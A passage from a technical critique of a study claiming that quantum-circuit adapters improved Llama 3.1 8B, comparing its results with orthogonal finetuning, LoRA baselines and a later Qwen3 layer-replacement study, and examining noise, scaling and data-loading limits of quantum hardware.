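One risk is that the same passages may occur in both the training text and the WikiText test. The team doesn't report checking for this. In the company's November study, which used a similar mixture, Amoussou and colleagues found 9.0% of the test's 13-word sequences in their full collection of Wikipedia text. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for the May training text.

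The adapter is small, but its size alone doesn't rule out memorisation as the source of the gain. An improvement of 0.014 nats per word over about 246,000 words comes to roughly 3,500 nats, or 5,000 bits, which is less than one bit per parameter. Memorised passages are probably not the main explanation, though, because there was so much training text for each parameter.

Extra training could also have helped through style, even without overlap between the training and test text. Meta's instruction training seems to have made Llama worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and training on two billion tokens of mostly ordinary prose could undo a little of that harm. Training any component in a suitable layer could have some of this effect.

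### The controls in the May paper

The team compared trained rotations with random ones on the compressed version of SmolLM2. They put a single adapter in front of one feed-forward weight matrix and measured perplexity on WikiText.

| Adapter in the small model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 35.21 |
| Leaves every number unchanged | 35.27 |
| Random sign flips | 35.27 |
| Random table, not a rotation | 38.38 |
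| Random rotation | 38.93 |
| Random reordering of the numbers | 41.59 |
| Trained rotation | 34.89 |

The first two rows should be identical, so the difference of 0.06 is presumably rounding error. The trained rotation's gain of 0.3 to 0.4 is well above that. The sign flips aren't a separate control if the adapter used the sign rule, which restores the original signs. That would explain why the score is the same to two decimal places.

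The random versions do badly because the frozen weights were trained on inputs in a particular arrangement, which a random rotation scrambles. So the experiment shows that training the rotations matters, which is unsurprising. It doesn't compare the trained rotations with a trained adapter that isn't a rotation, which would be necessary to attribute the gain to the quantum circuit.

In a larger experiment on the same small model, with adapters on all 210 projections, the team compared rotations with unconstrained tables, in which every entry can take any value. For 4×4 blocks, the unconstrained tables reached 34.23 and the plain rotations 34.73. This comparison is slightly unfair because each table has 16 parameters and each rotation has six. Comparing results with similar parameter counts is fairer, even though the block sizes differ.

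| Approximate size | Unconstrained tables | Plain rotations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million parameters | 34.23 | 34.36 |
| 1 million | 33.79 | 33.91 |
| 2 million | 33.25 | 33.34 |
| 4 million | 32.47 | 32.47 |

The rotations had slightly fewer parameters in each pair, which could account for most of the remaining differences. At these sizes, performance seems to depend on the number of trained parameters rather than the restriction to rotations. The team emphasise that rotations do about as well as unconstrained tables with half the parameters. That looks true for adapters of around 40 million parameters, where the rotations scored 27.97 and unconstrained tables of similar total size scored 28.83. The table above doesn't clearly show it, and the Llama adapter is far smaller than any adapter listed there.

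For Llama itself, the team published two more adapters at the same place in the model.

| Adapter before the seventh value projection | Parameters | Perplexity | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.877 | |
| 1,024 separate 4×4 rotations | 6,144 | 8.752 | 0.125 |
| One rotation of all 4,096 numbers, with the sign rule | 8.38 million | 8.618 | 0.259 |
| One unconstrained table | 16.77 million | 8.585 | 0.292 |

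The bottom row is the May paper's most informative result for this question. The unconstrained adapter gave the largest improvement of the three, yet a quantum circuit can't apply it the way it applies a rotation, because an unconstrained table generally changes the length of its input. Multiplying the value projection W by a freely chosen 4,096×4,096 table can produce any table of W's shape, as long as W's rows are independent, which they almost certainly are. The unconstrained adapter therefore amounts to ordinary fine-tuning of W, but with four times as many parameters as W has.

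Retraining one weight table with no quantum-compatible structure lowers perplexity more than twice as much as the small rotation adapter does, so extra training could in principle explain the gain. This doesn't settle the matter, because the adapter achieves 43% of the table's gain with 0.04% of its parameters. A small ordinary adapter might do just as well with as few parameters, but the team don't report training one in the same place.

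### Would LoRA have done as well?

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most popular kind of adapter, is the obvious baseline. The team compare their design favourably with it but report no LoRA result for Llama.

LoRA leaves the weight table W frozen and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + AB

A and B are thin trainable matrices. Their shared inner dimension, the rank r, controls the size of the adapter. At rank 1, A is a single column and B is a single row. For the value projection, the adapter then computes one weighted sum of the 4,096 inputs, multiplies a fixed pattern of 1,024 numbers by that sum, and adds the result to the output.

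*How Low Can You Go* (2026), a paper on very small adapters, gives the parameter count of a rank-r adapter as r × (inputs + outputs) for each weight table. With 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs, a rank-1 adapter has 5,120 parameters, a sixth fewer than the 6,144 in the quantum-compatible adapter.

People usually think of LoRA as much bigger than this because engineers tend to apply it throughout a model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a minimum of about 3 million parameters for Llama 3 8B, but that total covers 224 adapters, one for each of the seven projections in all 32 layers. Comparing it with a single adapter in one layer would mostly reflect the difference in the number of adapters.

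The published results don't show whether a rank-1 correction or the rotations would have lowered Llama's perplexity more. A rank-1 correction can push the output in only one direction, while the rotations adjust all 1,024 values in many small ways. Either could be the better fit for a general shift in style.

### An existing classical method

The rotation might have a real advantage over LoRA, but it wouldn't be a quantum advantage, because the adapter is almost the same as orthogonal finetuning (OFT), the classical method introduced in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*.

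The match is closest with OFTv2, a faster version from Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable*. It rotates the input in separate blocks and passes the result to a frozen weight table. Each rotation comes from Cayley's formula, written as

R = (I + S)(I − S)⁻¹

where S is skew-symmetric. Putting S = −K/2 gives exactly the formula in the May paper. The remaining difference in the calculation is the sign rule.

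Standard software for this already exists. *Parameter-efficient neural computing with programmable photonic meshes* (2026), a paper about computing with light, uses a variant called BOFT from Hugging Face's adapter library. With 4×4 blocks and one set of rotations, BOFT would have the same 6,144 independent parameters on Llama. *Parameter-Efficient Orthogonal Finetuning via Butterfly Factorization* (2023) points out that engineers can merge BOFT's rotations into the model's weights after training. The sign rule prevents this in the May adapter.

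Qiu and colleagues also compared OFTv2 with LoRA by fine-tuning Llama 2, an older Meta model, on WikiText and measuring perplexity on the same dataset. On the 7-billion-parameter version, OFTv2 reached a perplexity of 6.14 with 17.65 million trainable parameters, and LoRA reached 6.63 with 39.98 million. OFTv2 also did better on the 13-billion-parameter version, with a perplexity of 4.98 against 5.23.

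This is decent evidence that rotations can be an efficient choice, but it is limited. The adapters were almost 3,000 times the size of the one in the May paper. In the 7-billion-parameter results, LoRA also did much better on a model with 4-bit weights (5.74) than on the full-precision one (6.63), even though rounding the weights should make it slightly worse. The training settings may have mattered more than the choice of adapter.

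An exact rotation doesn't seem necessary either. A quantum gate has to preserve length, but OFTv2's tables do so only approximately, because it saves time by replacing the inverse in Cayley's formula with the first few terms of an infinite series. *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality* (2026) tested a shorter series than the default on six language-understanding tasks and found an average difference of 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.05, so being slightly off doesn't appear to hurt the classical method's scores.

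### How much can a few thousand parameters do?

Ordinary adapters with 6,144 parameters, or far fewer, can also affect a model with eight billion. The small number of added parameters is therefore not by itself a reason to credit the quantum circuit with the gain.

Morris and colleagues developed TinyLoRA, which fixes nearly all of a LoRA-style correction in advance and trains only a handful of numbers. They used it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model similar in size to Llama 3.1 8B. Training 13 parameters raised the model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 76% to 91%.

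One of their adapters had 6,272 parameters, almost the same number as the Llama adapter. With it, average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 53.8%, compared with 40.3% for the original model and 55.2% after retraining all 7.6 billion weights. Part of the improvement over the original model may come from a difference in set-up, because the researchers took the original model's scores from an earlier paper. That paper reported a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the original model, not 76%. Even so, the improvement is much larger than the 0.2 points on MMLU in the May paper.

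The comparison also favours TinyLoRA because of its training method and base model. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. The May team trained their adapter to predict text, which is much less effective with a tiny adapter. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning brought the Qwen model to 95% on GSM8K, while training on written-out answers brought it to 84%. Morris and colleagues also found that Llama models need roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

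Their tentative explanation is that the model already has the knowledge it needs, and only its style has to change. The Llama adapter could easily have changed only style too, which would fit both the small fall in perplexity and the flat benchmark scores.

### The November study

Six months after the first paper, three of its five authors ran a much better controlled experiment with Amoussou and Hans-Arno Jacobsen. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers and 30.5 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token. They removed whole layers and trained a small quantum module to replace them.

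The module receives the 2,048 numbers that represent a token in this model and processes them in five steps:

1. A classical "mixer" rescales the numbers and combines them in a fixed pattern, and a further function squeezes the results into a limited range.
2. The software divides them into 32 groups of 64. Each group goes to its own eight-qubit circuit, where the numbers set the angles of gates.
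3. Each circuit yields 64 measured values.
4. A classical "readout" forms weighted sums of those values.
5. A second mixer combines the groups, and the model adds the result to the original 2,048 numbers.

The module has 145,281 trained parameters, 90% of them in the classical readout. The circuits' adjustable gates account for 1,920, not counting the scales and offsets used to load the data.

The module was trained in two stages, first to imitate the layer it replaced and then to help the whole model predict text, with the model's other weights frozen. The second stage took 20,000 steps of one 1,024-token passage each, or about 20 million tokens. An ordinary computer simulated the circuits throughout.

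Amoussou and colleagues also checked whether their training text overlapped with the WikiText test. None of the test's 205,974 thirteen-word sequences appeared in the part of the collection they trained on. This eases the concern about overlap for the November training run but not for the May run, which was about a hundred times as long and used far more of Wikipedia.

The most useful results come from replacing a single layer in the middle of the model, where layers matter least. The researchers trained several replacements, including an ordinary neural network about the same size as the quantum module. They measured perplexity per token on WikiText and on C4, a large collection of general web pages.

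| What replaced the layer | Trained parameters | WikiText | C4 | BoolQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 8.672 | 14.305 | 88.5% |
| Nothing put in its place | 0 | 8.791 | 14.432 | Not reported |
| Classical mixers only | 8,193 | 8.315 | 13.853 | 85.0% |
| Mixers and circuits, no readout | 14,209 | 8.194 | 13.664 | 84.7% |
| Full quantum module | 145,281 | 8.144 | 13.628 | 84.1% |
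| Ordinary neural network | 142,537 | 7.969 | 13.323 | 82.4% |

A purely classical module of 8,193 parameters lowered WikiText perplexity by 4.1%, even though one of the model's layers had been removed. That is nearly three times the 1.4% reduction in the May paper, and the ratio would be larger if both studies measured perplexity per word. The mixers alone account for about two thirds of the full quantum module's gain on both texts, and the ordinary network did best.

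Amoussou and colleagues don't think that replacing a layer with 8,193 parameters made the model more capable. They attribute the result to the layer's low importance and to extra training, since the replacement module had 20,000 steps of training and the original model had none. They write that gains over the unmodified model "are not a capability claim". They also say they didn't run the proper comparison, which would be with the original model after the same training.

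The BoolQ column supports this reading. As perplexity improved, accuracy on these yes-or-no questions fell by 3.5 to 6 percentage points, and the researchers suspect the training text caused the drop. The order of the versions in the table is partly luck, because their BoolQ ranking changes when more layers are removed. The May adapter showed no such drop, possibly because its training text included BoolQ's own training questions, which do not appear in the description of the November mixture.

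The circuits contributed something in this experiment. Adding them to the mixers lowered WikiText perplexity from 8.315 to 8.194. But it also added 6,016 trained parameters, for a total of 14,209, and there was no ordinary network of that size for comparison. Each of these versions was trained only once, although repeat runs with four and eight layers removed gave almost identical scores.

### Does the circuit need to be quantum?

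A second experiment tested the circuits further by replacing the model's second layer. Deleting that layer raises perplexity from 8.672 to 11.941. The mixers alone gave a perplexity of 12.050 in the first run, no better than deleting the layer, while the full module reached 9.230. Without the readout, the module still reached 9.508, so the circuits helped reduce perplexity.

The researchers then disabled parts of the circuits to find out what that work depended on. In one version, they switched off the gates that entangle qubits. The state of entangled qubits can't be described one qubit at a time, which is the main reason large quantum circuits are hard to simulate. Without entanglement, an ordinary computer can treat each qubit separately, and the measured values reduce to simple combinations of sines and cosines of the inputs. In two other versions, the researchers kept the entangling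 gates but froze the circuits, once at their starting values and once with random gate angles, and trained only the classical parts.

| Replacement for the second layer | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|
| Full module, circuits trained and entangled | 9.230 |
| Entanglement switched off | 8.994 |
| Circuits frozen at their starting values | 9.039 |
| Circuits frozen at random angles | 9.077 |
| Ordinary neural network | 8.972 |

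All three weakened versions did better than the full module, by more than the choice of test passages can explain. Removing the most distinctively quantum part of the design improved performance, as did leaving the circuits untrained.

Training more parameters shouldn't in principle make a model worse, so the full module was probably just harder to train, which wouldn't show that entanglement is harmful. The evidence is also thin, with one training run for each frozen version and two for the version without entanglement (the second gave 9.002). Amoussou and colleagues reasonably conclude only that the benefit doesn't depend on trained, entangled circuits and that the order of the weakened versions means little. The module seems to need a fixed nonlinear transformation of its inputs, followed by a trained classical readout. They didn't test a classical module built from sines and cosines,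 which would have been the most direct replacement for the circuits.

The ordinary network beat the full module in all three training runs at this layer, by 2.9% to 6.7% depending on the run and the text. It also did better in nearly every comparison when the researchers removed one to sixteen consecutive layers.

### What this implies for Llama

The November module's failure to beat an ordinary network doesn't prove that the May Llama adapter would fail too, because the two designs differ. The module replaces layers instead of adjusting the input to one weight table, encodes numbers as gate angles instead of amplitudes, and has its own nonlinear steps and a large classical readout. The extra training may also have affected Llama differently, which is an older model with a different training history.

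But both studies had the same weakness, a base model that got no extra training, and in November a classical module gained more under those conditions than the Llama adapter did. Together with the unconstrained table on Llama itself, this makes it likely that most or all of the 1.4% came from training on more text. The rotations may still have been an efficient way to learn from that text. If so, the efficiency came from orthogonal finetuning, which has worked on ordinary computers since 2023.

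By then, Multiverse Computing had already extended the idea in Quasar 1.1, a compressed coding model released in September. It built the model by removing parts of GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and retraining the rest on a broad dataset. Some of that data came from a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B in which a quantum module replaced a sixth of the layers. Multiverse Computing reports that Quasar 1.1 improved on the previous Quasar by 6.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 4.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

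Those figures are for the whole retraining. The announcement doesn't give the share of quantum-generated data or the scores of a model retrained without it, so readers can't tell whether that data helped. A sixth of the layers is eight, as many as in the November study's main result, where the hybrid model predicted WikiText 0.9% worse than the original Qwen model. If the company used a similar module, there is no obvious reason to expect the hybrid model to write better training text than the original.

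Much of that text may not have come from a quantum processor. The company says it ran the circuits partly on IBM's machine and partly on a noise model, a classical simulation of the machine's errors. At the speed of the November module, the real processor would produce only a few hundred tokens a day.

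## Would larger circuits or more adapters give larger gains?

Adding more adapters to Llama lowers its perplexity further but makes it worse at reasoning. In noiseless calculations on a smaller model, larger circuits also help, though no current quantum processor could run them accurately enough to be useful.

Aizpurua and colleagues put adapters in front of 192 of Llama's 224 projections, six in each layer. They left out the last projection in each layer's feed-forward part because its input is so wide (14,336 numbers, or 3,584 blocks). Perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.877 to 8.393, or 5.45%. The paper doesn't list the number of parameters, but at 6,144 per adapter the total comes to about 1.2 million. With 192 times as many parameters, the gain was about four times the single adapter's. Some decline in gain per adapter is natural, because the team had already picked one of the best places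 for the single adapter.

The team say that this version did worse on reasoning benchmarks, but don't name the benchmarks or give the scores. They attribute the drop to extra adapters picking up more of the training text's fluency while disturbing the "reasoning circuits" in the frozen weights. Adapters can do this without changing the weights by altering the numbers that reach them. The team conclude that adapters belong in a few carefully chosen places.

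A simpler explanation is that the training text, mostly web pages and Wikipedia, undid some of Meta's instruction training. The 192 adapters closed nearly 30% of the gap in average surprise between the Instruct model and the non-Instruct version, though this figure is rough because the two scores come from different set-ups. A model that moves back towards plain text prediction could easily lose some of its reasoning ability. The team could distinguish between the explanations by training the same 192 adapters on worked solutions. If reasoning still got worse, the number of adapters would be the more likely cause.

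The 192-adapter version would have been impractical to run on the quantum processor because each token would need 3,072 packed circuits, which would take about ten hours at the speed of the 264-minute run. The team also reports no noise simulation for this version.

### Repairing a compressed model

The evidence on larger circuits comes from SmolLM2, the model the team had compressed from 135 million parameters to 94.8 million. Compression raised its perplexity on WikiText from 24.10 to 35.31. The team then added adapters to all 210 projections and trained them to repair the damage, using blocks of different sizes. A block of 2ⁿ numbers fits on n qubits.

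| Numbers per block | Qubits | Adapter parameters | Perplexity, plain rotation | Perplexity, with the sign rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.19 million | 34.73 | 34.68 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.44 million | 34.36 | 34.38 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.95 million | 33.91 | 34.01 |
| 64 | 6 | 3.98 million | 32.47 | 32.88 |
| 256 | 8 | 20.8 million | 30.25 | 31.25 |
| Full width (384 to 896) | 9 or 10 | 39.8 million | 27.97 | 29.94 |

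An ordinary computer calculated all of these scores without noise. The right-hand column is the one relevant to quantum hardware because the team's measurement method needs the sign rule.

Bigger blocks clearly do better. The two-qubit blocks recover about 6% of what compression lost on WikiText, and the full-width rotations recover 48%. But the full-width adapters add 39.8 million parameters, which brings the compressed SmolLM2 to 134.6 million, almost exactly the size of the original model. Its perplexity is still worse, at 29.94 compared with the original's 24.10.

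That would be a poor way to build a product, but the team meant the experiment as a test of how adapters behave. A more serious problem is that block size and parameter count rise together. An adapter for an input of d numbers, divided into blocks of b, has

parameters = d(b − 1)/2

so doubling the block size roughly doubles the number of trained parameters. The improvement down the table could come from rotating more numbers together or simply from training more parameters. The team didn't vary one while holding the other fixed.

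The team's claim that rotations do about as well as unconstrained tables, with half the parameters, is harder to defend once the sign rule applies. In their example, rotations with 20.8 million parameters scored 31.25, and tables with 41.8 million scored 28.83. Those scores are hard to call comparable when they differ by 2.4 points and the whole repair improves the score by about five. In the team's own results, an unconstrained version with only 17.5 million parameters also did better than the rotations, scoring 30.15.

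The sign rule is probably responsible for much of this. It makes no real difference with blocks of four numbers, but it loses a full point with blocks of 256 and about two points at full width. When a rotation mixes hundreds of numbers, the sign of an input is a much worse guide to the sign of the corresponding output. So the shortcut that makes the adapter practical on two qubits does more harm in the larger circuits, which are supposed to give larger gains.

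### What does "83% recovery" mean?

The paper's abstract reports "83% recovery of compression-induced degradation" without naming a benchmark. The figure comes from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. It is the result for the full-width adapters, which were not run on a quantum processor.

Compression had raised SmolLM2's perplexity on LAMBADA from 25.42 to 272.18, and the adapters brought it down to 46.20. That is a fall of 83%:

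(272.18 − 46.20) / 272.18 = 83%

Recovery normally means the share of the lost performance that came back, which is higher:

(272.18 − 46.20) / (272.18 − 25.42) = 92%

The team therefore understated their result on this test. (In nats, the recovery is 75%, because a logarithm gives less weight to very high perplexities.) But LAMBADA gives by far the most favorable result of the six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original | Compressed | Repaired | Share of loss recovered |
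|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 25.42 | 272.18 | 46.20 | 92% |
| WikiText, perplexity | 24.10 | 35.29 | 29.94 | 48% |
| HellaSwag | 43.0% | 32.8% | 35.3% | 25% |
| TriviaQA | 11.5% | 5.6% | 6.7% | 19% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 22.9% | 23.3% | No real loss |
| BoolQ | 43.0% | 48.7% | 51.8% | No loss |

On the two accuracy tests where compression clearly lowered scores, the adapters recovered at most a quarter of the loss. The MMLU scores are all slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. On BoolQ, the repaired model beat the original, but always answering "yes" would score about 62%. The team acknowledge that the BoolQ scores are close to noise.

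The pattern resembles the one in Llama, where perplexity also improved more than accuracy did.

### Arithmetic, and a disagreement about 2 + 2

The team also list six questions that the repaired model answered correctly but both the original and the compressed model got wrong: 2 + 2, 7 × 6, 7 × 4, 13 + 6, 22 − 14 and the square root of 169. For example, the original model answered 29 for 13 + 6.

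These are chosen examples, like the two science questions for Llama, and the paper doesn't report how many sums the team tried or how many the repaired model got wrong. The team suggest that compression distorts the sizes of numbers inside the model and that rotations correct them, which might matter more for arithmetic than for ordinary prose. They say the mathematics in the training text could explain the result equally well, and they would need to train on different mixtures of text to find out.

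The list isn't quite reliable. In it, the original SmolLM2 "rambles" when asked for 2 + 2 and never answers 4, but in another table in the same paper, of answers generated on the quantum processor, the original model gets 2 + 2 right. Different wording or random sampling could explain this, since a model this small may well answer correctly on one attempt and not the next. If so, the list is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the adapters.

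The table of answers from the quantum processor covers four questions, and only the answer to 9 × 6 is clearly better than the original model's. The table also marks "the liver" as the correct answer to a question about the largest organ, which is right only if the full question asked about internal organs. In these tests, the processor ran 144 two-qubit blocks per token, which is enough for one adapter in SmolLM2 but not for 210.

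### Why larger circuits fail on present hardware

An exact circuit for an arbitrary rotation needs roughly four times as many gates for each added qubit, and sometimes more at small sizes. Every gate can introduce an error. The team simulated these errors for SmolLM2 with adapters on all 210 projections, using the error rates of IBM's processor and 1,024 shots per circuit.

| Qubits per block | Gates per circuit | Total gate error | Perplexity with noise |
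|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 1.2% | 45.50 |
| 3 | 233 | 11.9% | 1,189 |
| 4 | 1,265 | 51.8% | 2.3 million |
| 5 | 5,857 | 96.9% | 49 million |
| 8 | 397,846 | About 100% | 82 million |

At three qubits the model no longer produces coherent language, and at four it produces random tokens. The team calls this a sharp phase transition. The change is sharp, but an increase in errors is enough to explain it. Between two and three qubits, the number of gates rises about tenfold, errors rise with it, and those errors propagate through 210 adapters.

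Even the two-qubit score is worse than the 35.31 without adapters. It also conflicts with the 34.92 that the team reports elsewhere, perhaps for a run with more shots.

A rough calculation makes 45.50 easier to believe. In the team's earlier test with adapters in nine places, using 1,024 simulated shots raised perplexity by 0.78. If the increase were proportional to the number of adapters, 210 of them would add about 18 points, so the simulated increase of 10.8 is not surprising. With 8,192 shots, perplexity in the nine-place test rose by only 0.05, which scales up to about 1.2 for 210 adapters. That would still be almost twice the 0.63 by which the 210 two-qubit adapters lowered perplexity. The increase may not scale so simply, but 34.92 looks optimistic.

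Better hardware would help, but a four-qubit circuit would need gate error rates about 60 times lower to be as reliable as the present two-qubit one. An eight-qubit circuit would need rates about 20,000 times lower. Error-corrected quantum computers could in principle reach such rates by using many physical qubits to represent one reliable logical qubit.

For the near future, the team propose replacing each exact circuit with a shorter one that approximates the same rotation. They found that the full-width rotations in SmolLM2 generate only about 5% to 8% as much entanglement as random rotations could, so shorter circuits may be good enough. But low entanglement often makes a calculation easier for ordinary computers too. Tensor networks, the method behind the company's own compression product, take advantage of this.

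### The argument for scaling up

The team's case for quantum hardware rests on how few parameters a circuit needs. Ten qubits hold 1,024 amplitudes. A general rotation of 1,024 numbers has

1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776

free parameters. A quantum circuit can instead consist of simple gates on neighbouring qubits, arranged in alternating layers like bricks in a wall. With one adjustable number per qubit in each layer, 200 layers on ten qubits have only 2,000 parameters, and the circuit still acts on all 1,024 amplitudes. Each additional qubit doubles the number of amplitudes but adds only 200 parameters.

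Aizpurua and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer could apply the same rotation, but claim that the circuit has the advantage of describing it in compressed form. Multiverse Computing's announcement was less careful. It said the May run showed that quantum circuits can improve a language model "in a scalable way", although the run used the smallest useful circuits and the team's own simulation breaks down at the next size up.

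The parameter counts are correct, but the 2,000-parameter circuit can't do everything that the 523,776-parameter rotation can. Changing 2,000 numbers can move a rotation in at most 2,000 independent directions, while the full set of rotations has 523,776. Similarly, the formula y = ax + b covers the whole horizontal axis, but its two parameters can only produce straight lines. *Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks*, a review by Monbroussou, Periyasamy and colleagues (2026) for the quantum computing company Terra Quantum, makes the general point that the number of independent parameters limits which operations a circuit can reach.

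A small family of rotations might still contain the useful ones, but the SmolLM2 study doesn't test this, because its large blocks had the full number of parameters. The team therefore combine the low perplexity of one design with the low parameter count of another. With 2,000 parameters each, 210 adapters would have 420,000 in total. The study's rotations of about that size, with three-qubit blocks, reached a perplexity of 34.38, not 29.94. The ten-qubit circuits could do better if their structure happened to suit the model, but finding out would require training them.

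Training them wouldn't require a quantum computer. Koike-Akino, Tonin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum-PEFT*, built adapters from the same kind of circuit and trained them with standard machine-learning software. In their simplest design, a rotation of N numbers with L entangling layers has

parameters = (2L + 1) log₂ N − 2L

For Llama's 4,096 numbers, a circuit with one entangling layer needs 34 parameters. They report using 5 to 25 times fewer parameters than LoRA, the standard small adapter, with competitive results on language and image tasks. This is good evidence that circuit-shaped adapters can work with fewer parameters. It also means that a company can get this reduction on an ordinary graphics card.

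### Twelve qubits are easy to simulate

Llama's 4,096 numbers fit on 12 qubits, since 2¹² is 4,096. To simulate 12 qubits exactly, an ordinary computer has to store 4,096 amplitudes, which are the numbers it had before loading them into the quantum processor. Simulating 200 layers of gates would take about 20 million multiplications per token, or 0.25% of what the rest of Llama needs.

According to Monbroussou and colleagues, the largest supercomputers can no longer exactly simulate an arbitrary circuit at around 45 to 50 qubits. To fill 50 qubits the way the May adapter does, a model would have to represent each token with about a million billion numbers, so making language models somewhat wider doesn't bring this method closer to a quantum advantage.

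A designer could use more qubits than the numbers require, or load the numbers as gate angles, but circuits too large to simulate are hard to train. In many designs, the effect of changing any one parameter shrinks exponentially as qubits are added, until the quantum computer must run the circuit an enormous number of times to detect which direction is an improvement. Researchers call this a barren plateau. Circuits with enough structure to avoid it are often easy to simulate, although Monbroussou and colleagues cite a few recent designs that seem to avoid both problems.

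Training on the quantum processor would also be less convenient, and avoiding it was the main convenience of the May experiment. A standard method for measuring how the output responds to each parameter takes two circuit evaluations per parameter, so 2,000 parameters would need 4,000 evaluations per training step, each with its own shots.

### Loading and reading the numbers

A circuit with few trained parameters can still take a long time to run, because the processor has to load the input first. *Asymptotically Optimal Circuit Depth for Quantum State Preparation and General Unitary Synthesis* (2021) proves that preparing a general n-qubit state takes a number of gates proportional to 2ⁿ. For 12 qubits, that means thousands of gates, with new settings for every token. At the present error rate of 0.18% per two-qubit gate, 4,000 such gates would cause about seven errors per run before the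 trained part of the circuit began.

The company's researchers now seem to accept this. In their later study, Amoussou and colleagues rejected amplitude loading as impractical at the width of a modern language model, so their module uses gate angles.

Reading the result is just as awkward. *A Quantum Speed-Up for Approximating the Top Eigenvectors of a Matrix* (2024) analyses the May paper's method of taking square roots of measured frequencies. To estimate the sizes of d amplitudes to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to use

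shots = (1/ε²) × ln(2d/δ)

If the 4,096 numbers are similar in size, each amplitude is about 1/64. By this formula, estimating them all to within 10% with 95% confidence would take about 4.9 million shots. At 250 microseconds per shot, the pauses alone would last 20 minutes for one adapter and one token. In the May run, they lasted about half a minute. More sophisticated measurements can also recover the signs, but they still need many copies of the state. According to *Quantum algorithms* (2023), a survey of the field, the number of copies needed to recover all of a state's amplitudes grows roughly in proportion to d.

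The two-qubit blocks are small enough to avoid these problems, but too small to provide the exponential growth that the scaling argument depends on. The team calculates that all 1,024 blocks together can count as one 12-qubit operation, in which ten qubits identify the block and two hold its contents. A brickwork circuit would need at least four layers to match this operation on one measure of how thoroughly an operation links two groups of qubits. But random blocks score just as well on that measure, and the processor ran only separate two-qubit circuits, not the 12-qubit operation, while an ordinary computer kept track of the blocks.

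### The best reply

A defender of the approach could answer that the loading and reading problems are specific to this design, and that small quantum computers may have advantages on ordinary data. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) support this in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, where they prove that a small quantum computer can do certain kinds of classification and data reduction that would require exponentially more memory on any classical machine. The proof doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard for classical computers.

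In the method developed by Zhao and colleagues, the computer receives one random sample at a time, applies a small quantum operation that depends on it, and discards it, so it never loads the whole dataset. Over many samples, these operations approximate querying the entire dataset in superposition. The computer then measures only enough to build a compact model. In simulations on film reviews and genetic data from single cells, Zhao and colleagues needed fewer than 60 logical qubits and estimated memory savings of 10,000 to 1,000,000 times over the classical methods they compared.

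Quantum hardware could someday save memory in machine learning, but this advantage appears when a dataset is too large for the classical machine's memory and the answer is small. The theorems don't cover Llama's adapter, because its input is only 4,096 numbers, which the classical computer already holds, and the next step of the model requires all 4,096 outputs for every token.

The hardware is also some way off. Monbroussou and colleagues estimate that a modest quantum network with about 50 logical qubits would need 10,000 to 100,000 physical ones, while the processor in San Sebastián has 156. Aizpurua told Live Science that future work would try to encode the entire quantum circuit directly, instead of only the adapters, in the hope of beating purely classical methods with fewer parameters. A design that kept its data in qubits through many steps could at least do more computation each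 time it loaded data. But it would have to replace much more of the language model with quantum operations than one small rotation, and the May results provide little evidence about whether that would work.
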